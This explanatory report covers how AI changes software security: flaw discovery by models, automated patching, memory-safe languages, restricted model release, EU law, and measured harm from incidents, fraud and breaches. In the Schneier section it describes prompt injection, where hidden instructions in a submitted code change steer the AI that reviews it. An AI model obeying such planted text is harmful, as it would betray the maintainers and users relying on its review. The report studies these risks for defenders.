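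After nine months of Microsoft's updates, 70 distinct flaws from this comparison still worked, and only 16 of them had been found by more than one model. This may understate the overlap, because the 70 exclude everything Microsoft had already fixed, which probably included the flaws that were easiest to find. Microsoft had directly repaired 48 of the models' 64 most serious findings, those that could let an attacker run code or gain extra rights. These figures count a flaw once for each model that found it. Separate searchers therefore seem to overlap much more on the dangerous flaws than on the rest.

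The same results allow a rough estimate of how many flaws the components held, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in the twelve components during the nine months, and the models had found 58 of them, or about a quarter. The models also found 70 flaws that still worked, bringing their total to roughly 128 distinct flaws. If these too were a quarter of the total, the components held about 500 flaws. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When the researchers ran the best model again with different tools, it found another 76 flaws that still worked.

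A search can also stop finding new flaws while many remain. The table shows how many new flaws three of the models found with each additional million tokens per component.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

A company that used only Grok might have concluded that its code had few flaws left, while Sol was still finding dozens. A model can start finding fewer flaws because it has reached its own limits. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component, but the gap between the models is too large to be mainly chance. OpenAI, which makes Sol, helped fund the work.

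#### New flaws replace old ones

Programmers also keep adding flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the stock of undiscovered flaws as a pool that drains and refills:

change in stock = new flaws − flaws found − flaws removed in other ways

The number of flaws found each year is proportional to the number still undiscovered. Suppose a large program has 10,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 1,000 a year, searchers find 10% a year, and nothing else removes any. The number undiscovered stays at 10,000 because searchers find as many flaws as programmers add. If AI then makes searching five times as fast, searchers find more than 4,000 flaws in the first year but only about 1,400 in the fifth. The number undiscovered gradually settles at 2,000, at which point searchers again find 1,000 a year.

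After the temporary surge in discoveries in this example, the average flaw still survives only two years instead of ten, which gives attackers less time to find it. In the long run, the repair team's workload depends on how many flaws programmers add, not on how fast anyone searches. If AI-written code doubled the number of new flaws, the stock of flaws would settle at 4,000 and the team would have twice as many to fix every year.

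#### Torvalds on the flood of patches

In November 2026, one part of Linux showed a first sign that the flood might be easing. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on a component called eBPF, had said that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

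This is one developer's report about one component. It does not show that eBPF is running out of flaws, because a queue of reports can also shrink when people fix flaws faster. The number of changes to Linux is not a reliable guide either. The first test release of version 7.4 was the largest in the kernel's history, but Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, notes that developers may have rushed to get their work in because they expected that version to receive long-term support.

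Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July, 974 in September and about 1,400 in October, so its monthly total had not peaked by then. These totals would also rise if Microsoft were working through its backlog faster, which is what a defender should do. In May Torvalds called AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with a long-term benefit (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*). The pool model supports that view for software whose maintainers can keep up.

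### Automated repair

If AI could write reliable patches, many more maintainers could keep up. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the largest public test of this, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final. Without human help, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. A patch earned three to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned one or two, because a fix saves developers more time.

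DARPA announced that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the winning system, Atlantis, produced plausible patches for 42 flaws, but the organisers gave it credit for only 31 after inspecting them by hand. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the repair component of Atlantis, defines a plausible patch as one that stops the known attack and passes the program's tests. A correct patch must remove the flaw itself without changing what the program should do. Automatic tests alone would not have caught the roughly one quarter of Atlantis's plausible patches that earned no credit.

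Most teams submitted patches that were accurate more than 75% of the time, but two teams managed only 32% and 23%, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few programs. Ordinary technical failures affected the ranking even more. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crippled two of the leading systems. If Atlantis used its whole budget, each credited patch cost about $4,400, including the cost of finding the flaw.

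Models have improved a great deal since then. But the competition may have been easier than ordinary maintenance, because the organisers based most of the planted flaws on known ones. Google said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people reviewed every fix before submission.

Reviewing code changes is also becoming a bottleneck. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux developer at the chip designer Arm, gave up some reviewing because of the volume of AI-generated changes. Stoakes told The Register, as quoted by Slashdot, that such changes had gone from arriving weekly to making up half of everything awaiting review.

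### Safer languages and proofs

Programmers can also prevent whole classes of flaw by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. Older languages such as C allow memory errors like the one in FFmpeg's decoder, but Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them.

Google has published the best-known results, from its Android phone software. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because Google wrote new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust rather than because it rewrote old code. Much of the old code became safer with age, as people found its flaws and stopped adding new ones. In November 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in five million lines, and people have had less time to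 examine that code, but the difference is so large that it is unlikely to disappear.

Rewriting old programs is riskier, because the new version has to reproduce behaviour that other software relies on and that may be undocumented. AI could reduce the work, since a model can run both versions on the same inputs and correct any differences. But even a perfect translation into Rust would keep mistakes in the program's logic, so it would not have prevented React2Shell or the missing database rules in the Lovable applications.

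A machine-checked proof can rule out logical mistakes as well. Engineers specify exactly what a program must do, then prove that the code always does it, and a separate program checks every step of the proof. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, not counting work on the tools. At that rate, proving a million lines correct would take more than 1,200 person-years.

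Machine-checked proofs do reduce bugs in software where someone has done the work of writing them. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah tested compilers with random programs and reported more than 300 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found a few bugs in the parts the proof did not cover, but none of the kind usual in other compilers in the part it did. Proofs also depend on assumptions about things outside the program, so a proof about software cannot rule out a flaw in the processor that runs it.

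A commenter on Schneier on Security asked whether formal proofs about software would stay too expensive for general use. Such proofs suit AI particularly well because a checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. They also give more assurance than tests, which can miss errors in a patch. The remaining risk is that a proof establishes the wrong statement, so people would still have to decide what the program should do. That is hard for a web browser and much easier for a component that checks digital signatures.

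### Schneier's five unknowns

Schneier on Security's April 2026 essay on "instant software" (programs that AI writes on demand) listed five unknowns on which an optimistic future depends. One was how well AI could find flaws in commercial software without its source code. In the Windows test, the models found flaws in all twelve components, which largely settles that question. But Sol found 37% fewer flaws when the researchers removed the names of functions and data that Microsoft publishes for its programs, and 67% fewer without the tool that turns compiled code into something readable. A company that searches its own source code therefore probably keeps some of its advantage.

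Two more unknowns were how much better AI would become at writing secure code, and how quickly it could produce reliable updates that customers would install. Models have made clear progress on writing code, though more than half of the working solutions from the best recent model in Endor Labs' test were still insecure. Progress on updates is much less certain, because customers have to install them and software licences usually let only the vendor issue patches. Schneier imagines networks that scan and repair themselves, but points out that this would require new rules on compatibility, liability and the right to repair.

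The essay also left open how many flaws would remain, how subtle they would be, and how well attackers would coordinate. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it against everyone who runs the software. Defenders get a similar benefit only if they share what they find. Otherwise, each has to do its own search. The last unknown, which Schneier called "a biggie", was whether attackers could manipulate the defenders' own AI. For example, an attacker could submit a change to an open-source project with hidden instructions for the model that reviews it. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, succeeds much less often than it did in April, but it still sometimes works.

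#### Systems that never receive a fix

Better tools for finding flaws do little for owners of devices that no longer receive patches. A patch for a current router can even harm owners of the previous model if both share the flaw and the maker fixes only the newer one, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's ideas to "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology. AI may end attackers' shortage of skilled people while these organisations still defend themselves by hand.

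Whether AI reduces total harm depends heavily on which organisations suffer break-ins now. Suppose AI halves break-ins at well-kept organisations and quadruples them at neglected ones. If 90 of 100 break-ins a year are at well-kept organisations, the total falls from 100 to 85. If each group has 50, the total rises to 225.

For owners who cannot patch an old system, Schneier suggests AI tools that inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach it. A firewall blocked attacks this way for one target in the PaperCut campaign. Filtering is a weaker defence than patching, because the attacker can keep changing the attack until it gets past the filter.

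### Restricting the strongest models

A developer can give defenders a head start by withholding its strongest model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This prevents the dangerous middle stage only if defenders find and repair most of the flaws before the head start ends. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, attackers have 90 zero-days when each side has found 100 flaws. If only defenders get the new model and find 500, the attackers' total falls to 50. If attackers then get an equally good model and also find 500, their total rises to 250. It would be only 50 if defenders had found 900 by then. Seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a patch.

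The head start is also temporary. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so other leading developers' models could be expected to match it around November 2026. Open-weight models, which developers cannot restrict after release, still trail in unguided search. The three in the Windows test found 13 to 19 flaws each, while xAI's flagship model found 25, Anthropic's 56 and OpenAI's 116. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $11 per flaw. Based on what Microsoft's reward programme might pay, its findings were worth more than those of xAI's Grok, at a twentieth of the cost.

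Open-weight models do much better when someone tells them where to look. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's AI tools had already found. The best open-weight model found 62 of them, with up to four attempts at each. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, and all of them missed 11 others, nine of which were in C code. The researchers work for AISLE. The models' training data may also have included some descriptions of the flaws.

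In a harder test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against treating success in such tests as evidence of real discovery, because most of the cost of a search goes into reaching the right part of the program.

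But a published patch gives attackers the same information that these tests provide, namely which file to examine. Restricted release should therefore delay the discovery of zero-days more than it delays attacks on newly patched flaws. The PaperCut attacker, who started from a patch, needed only a DeepSeek model. Restriction also puts some defenders at a disadvantage, since a volunteer project or a small hospital is less likely than a large software company to be selected as a partner.

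### Legal duties on software makers

Restricting an AI model gives a company no reason to repair a camera it no longer sells. The European Union tried to create one with the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must test it regularly and supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. Where practical, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

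Under the Act's timetable, the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The duties to build secure products and repair them apply from 11 December 2027.

Cheap AI searches could make these duties much stronger in practice. It is harder for a maker to argue that nobody could have found a subtle flaw before release when a model like Sol can find flaws in compiled Windows components at an average cost of $37 each. The updated EU rules on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, add another incentive. They treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation if defective software injures them or destroys their personal data, though businesses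 cannot use the rules to recover their own losses.

The Act largely exempts volunteers who write open-source code without selling it, which spares them duties they could not meet but does not reduce their backlogs. Companies that build such code into their products must deal with its flaws and report them to the people who maintain it, which may bring some projects more help. The Act also does little for equipment already in use. Its reporting duty covers older products, but its repair duties apply only to products sold from 11 December 2027 or substantially modified after that date. A router sold in November 2027 could stay in use for ten years without the Act ever requiring its maker to patch it.

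## Whether measured harm has grown with use

Americans reported losing three times as much money to internet crime in 2025 as in 2021. But the losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the rise alone is poor evidence of AI's effect.

Better evidence would include harm per use, total harm and the size of the worst events, each compared with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Researchers can't observe a world without AI, so they rely on substitutes, such as the trend before AI spread or people's record at the same task. No complete set of these figures exists for security.

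### Counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Human editors check each submission, and most of the material comes from journalists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while TechRound gives 346 for 2025. Totals for past years change as editors add old cases. The Stanford report also notes that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

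The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 101 between August and October 2025. Daniel Atherton, who compiles its roundups, warns against treating such changes as changes in harm (Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and then worked backwards through the local news. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023.

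Only 11 of the 148 are in Atherton's group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 27 are scams. Most of the rest, such as fake political videos and court filings that cite invented cases, have little to do with computer security.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models classify events as incidents (actual harm) or hazards (possible harm). In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

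The monitor's definition of harm is very broad. Its entries for 10 November include a fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge a £154 million takeover bid, but also job cuts at the airline Qantas and a forecast of unemployment in Germany.

The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, when it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it is still reclassifying earlier events, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Some of the apparent growth across that date may therefore come from the new method. The monitor can also count one long-running story twice, because it gathers articles about an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event.

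Press attention can raise or lower both counts. Journalists may report more AI mishaps because readers are interested in AI, and may stop reporting a type of scam once it becomes routine. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, about 60 times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide.

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news partly corrects for growing interest in AI. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD monitor, reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of AI-related news events. According to the monitor's current website, the share has fallen. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If newspapers triple their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, incidents become a smaller share of AI news even if AI is as harmful as before.

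### Incidents compared with use

No public figure measures all use of AI, but two cover part of it. One is OpenAI's count of the people who use ChatGPT each week (Willison, 2024; ITdaily, *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*). The other is Google's count of the tokens its AI systems process each month (Google, *I/O 2026*, 2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 | 1.6 times |
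| ChatGPT's weekly users (August) | 200 million | 700 million | 3.5 times |
| Google's monthly tokens (May) | 9.7 trillion | 480 trillion | 49 times |

Incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 56%, while incidents per Google token fell by about 97%. The gap between these results shows how rough the comparison is. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* explains that token counts mainly reflect computing effort and grow faster than actual usage. User counts understate growth in usage, because they treat someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who runs agents all day. Many of the incidents also involve facial recognition, cars or other systems unrelated to either company's chatbots.

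Still, recorded incidents probably grew more slowly than use in 2025. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that they grew 55% that year, close to the earlier rate of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

The gap may have closed since then. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by 2 November 2026, according to Sacra, equivalent to growth of about 38% every nine months since August 2025. The number of incidents added to the database every three months rose by 47% over nine months, or by 32% without the Kosovo cases. On these figures, incidents per user hardly changed in 2026, although Atherton's warning about clusters also applies to the rest of the batch.

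### Data breaches

The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, has counted data breaches for two decades. Its totals also include other exposures of personal data, and it calls them all "compromises". Its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a record 3,322 compromises for 2025, 5% more than in 2024. Its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) gives 1,803 for the first half of 2026, only 4% more than the 1,732 in its *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025).

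Compromises rose from 774 in the first quarter of 2026 to 1,029 in the second, when the surge in newly found flaws began. But one quarter is a short period, and the centre had recorded a higher total in an earlier quarter.

The number of people affected depends mostly on a few very large breaches, so it can mislead about the trend. Companies sent 1.37 billion notices to victims in 2024, about 279 million in 2025, and 471 million in the first half of 2026. A single breach, of the education platform Canvas, accounted for 275 million of the 2026 notices, and some of those victims may live outside the United States. Without that breach, the total would have been 196 million, 18% more than in the first half of 2025.

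The centre says AI helped to increase zero-day attacks, which caused 14 compromises in the first half of 2026, compared with 17 in all of 2025. This could be an early sign of the effect many researchers expect, but the numbers are small, and attackers can use one zero-day against several companies.

Companies also disclose less than they used to about how breaches happen. In 2020 nearly every company that reported a breach explained the cause. By 2023 only 55% of notices gave details of the attack, and the share fell to 30% in 2025 and 24% in the first half of 2026. About three-quarters of the latest notices therefore can't be used to tell whether AI has changed how criminals break in.

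### Fraud and ransomware

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses rose 26%, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion.

Most of this money was lost to deception rather than break-ins, and patching software does little to prevent deception. Investment fraud cost $8.65 billion, up from $6.57 billion, according to Security Point Break (2026). That rise made up almost half of the total increase. Losses to criminals posing as government officials nearly doubled, to $798 million. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, reports only $435 million in losses in its data breach category.

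The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. They involved losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. Even if none of those losses would have occurred without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the year's increase. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a minimum, which is reasonable because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. But some of the victims the FBI counted would have lost money to an ordinary scam anyway.

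The FBI attributes many cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The growth of those organisations could raise losses even without AI. AI might also make their workers more productive, so both could contribute.

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. Victims reported losing $3 billion this way in 2025, of which about $30 million, or 1%, was in complaints linked to AI. The share is low even though this crime seems well suited to AI, which can imitate a person's writing style or voice.

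Ransomware losses are especially hard to measure. The FBI recorded losses of about $60 million in 2023, $12 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025, but these figures leave out lost business and the cost of replacing equipment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims worldwide paid $1.25 billion in ransoms in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Payments can fall because fewer attacks succeed or because more victims refuse to pay, so they are a poor measure of how many organisations were hit.

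Insurers have a better denominator, because they know how many policies they have sold. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, reported that about 1.5% of its policyholders made a claim in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2023. But insurers often require customers to fix obvious weaknesses, so insured firms are probably better protected than most.

The British government's yearly survey also covers firms that never report an attack to the police. In the 2025 edition, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, down from 50% in the 2024 edition, mainly because small firms noticed fewer fraudulent emails. Fewer of these emails may have arrived, or AI may have made them more convincing. The estimated share of businesses hit by ransomware rose from less than 0.5% to 1%.

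### Whether the trends changed as AI spread

If AI had sharply increased cybercrime, the yearly totals might have risen faster as more people used AI. The table compares the two longest American series with ChatGPT's growth.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | US data compromises | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | about 1,860 | not yet released |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | about 1,800 | released in November |
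| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 3,202 | 100 million (November) |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 3,152 | 200 million (August) |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 3,322 | 700 million (August) |

Reported losses grew by 49% in 2022 and by 21% to 33% in each of the next three years. There is no sign of faster growth after ChatGPT appeared.

Data compromises rose by almost 80% in 2023, but that year's models were poor at hacking. Part of the increase is better explained by a criminal group that used one zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations around the world. If AI had caused the jump, compromises should have kept rising sharply as the models improved and gained users, but the yearly count rose by only 4% between 2023 and 2025.

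A smooth trend doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because better defences could have offset it. The yearly series also end before the release of the models that raised the most concern, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026. The latest half-year count of data breaches stops in June, before the PaperCut and PHP attacks. VulnCheck's record of exploited flaws, which also rose only slightly, stops in June too.

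The evidence therefore counts fairly strongly against a large rise in total harm from AI up to 2025. It is much weaker for 2026.

### Self-driving cars as a comparison

Operators of self-driving cars know how far their cars have driven, so harm can be measured relative to use, which security data don't allow. It can also be compared with the harm caused by human drivers on the same streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-documented fleet of driverless taxis in the United States.

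The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims involving Waymo's driverless cars with those involving human drivers. In the first 3.8 million driverless miles, there were three claims for property damage and none for injury. By 25.3 million miles, there were nine for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Property claims tripled, but their rate per mile fell by more than half. Insurance claims do not depend on press attention, although Waymo has an interest in the result.

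Waymo's fleet had driven 96 million miles by June 2025. The company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 80% fewer with any injury. At that rate, the cars would have to drive five times as far as the people they replaced to be in as many injury crashes.

Even this record is too short to settle how the cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had about one death over the same distance.

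Crash rates also don't show when a whole fleet shares a fault. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars misjudged how it would move. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. It issued another software recall in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets, a failure that would hardly affect a count of crashes per mile.

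At least six incidents in Atherton's latest batch involve Waymo, including robotaxis that drove into closed motorway construction zones in two states. The database does not include mileage, so these cases cannot show whether the cars are getting safer.

Parts of this method would work in security. Companies could publish how many times AI agents delete data or make unwanted purchases per thousand tasks, and compare that rate with the rate for employees doing the same work. They would first need to agree on a unit of use, since one "task" may be correcting a spelling mistake and another reconfiguring a server.

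Deliberate attacks are harder to measure this way, because attackers adapt. Last year's crash rate for a car is a fair guide to next year's on the same streets, because rain and potholes do not change in response to the car's software. Attackers, by contrast, look for situations in which a system fails and return to them. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, an automated attacker that learned from its results succeeded far more often than a fixed list of attacks. The standard methods for estimating cyber risk have a related weakness because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, their designers assumed human attackers whose behaviour stayed fairly stable.

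### Forecasts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two forecasts early enough to compare with what happened. In January 2024 it predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers mainly with gathering information about victims and deceiving them, and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

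The prediction about deception was largely correct. The FBI's AI-related complaints include investment scams, impersonation and technical support fraud, and the first widely discussed espionage campaign run mostly by AI became public only in November 2025. The prediction about volume is harder to assess. Many measures of attacks rose, but they had been rising for years, so a forecaster who ignored AI would probably have predicted the same.

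The NCSC also expected sophisticated uses to remain limited to attackers with good data, expertise and resources. This was mostly right until the end of the two years, when one person used commercial AI tools to break into Mexican government agencies.

In May 2025 the NCSC said that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure and that AI would almost certainly shorten this time further by 2027. The time has since shortened for some well-known flaws, and AI sped up the PaperCut attack. It is less clear whether the time has shortened for flaws in general, because the number exploited within a month of publication hardly changed in early 2026.

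The NCSC also predicted a growing divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The PaperCut campaign fits this prediction, since owners who had patched promptly were safe from its exploits. But nobody has measured the divide across all organisations, and a few striking cases cannot confirm the prediction.

The NCSC's boldest forecast was that advanced attacks automated end-to-end were unlikely before 2027. The automated attack that Google described in November 2026 may not contradict this, because it targeted flaws that already had patches and so may not count as "advanced". Even if it does, one case is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since the NCSC had only called such attacks unlikely. The case does suggest that the NCSC expected automation to arrive somewhat later than it did.

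### The judgement of 272 experts

There are almost no data on the largest disasters, so researchers ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds of questions about 24 AI risks in late 2025.

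They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks an average 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, the figure fell to 12%. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

These percentages cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, so an expert who worried only about engineered diseases could have given a high answer. The financial threshold is also ambiguous. Some estimates already put ordinary cybercrime losses above $100 billion a year, so the answer depends on whether an expert imagined one huge attack or the sum of many small ones.

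The study's range of 15 to 27.5% around the 21% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues state that the values summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against how often such events happen. They also left the "pragmatic" efforts mostly undefined, so two experts who gave the same lower figure may have had different policies in mind.

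The study is useful mainly for comparing risks. In the panel's estimates of catastrophic risk, weapons and cyberattacks were among the five most severe risks, with or without extra precautions. The experts answered before Mythos Preview and before the damaging attacks on water and refrigeration systems in 2026, so some might answer differently now.
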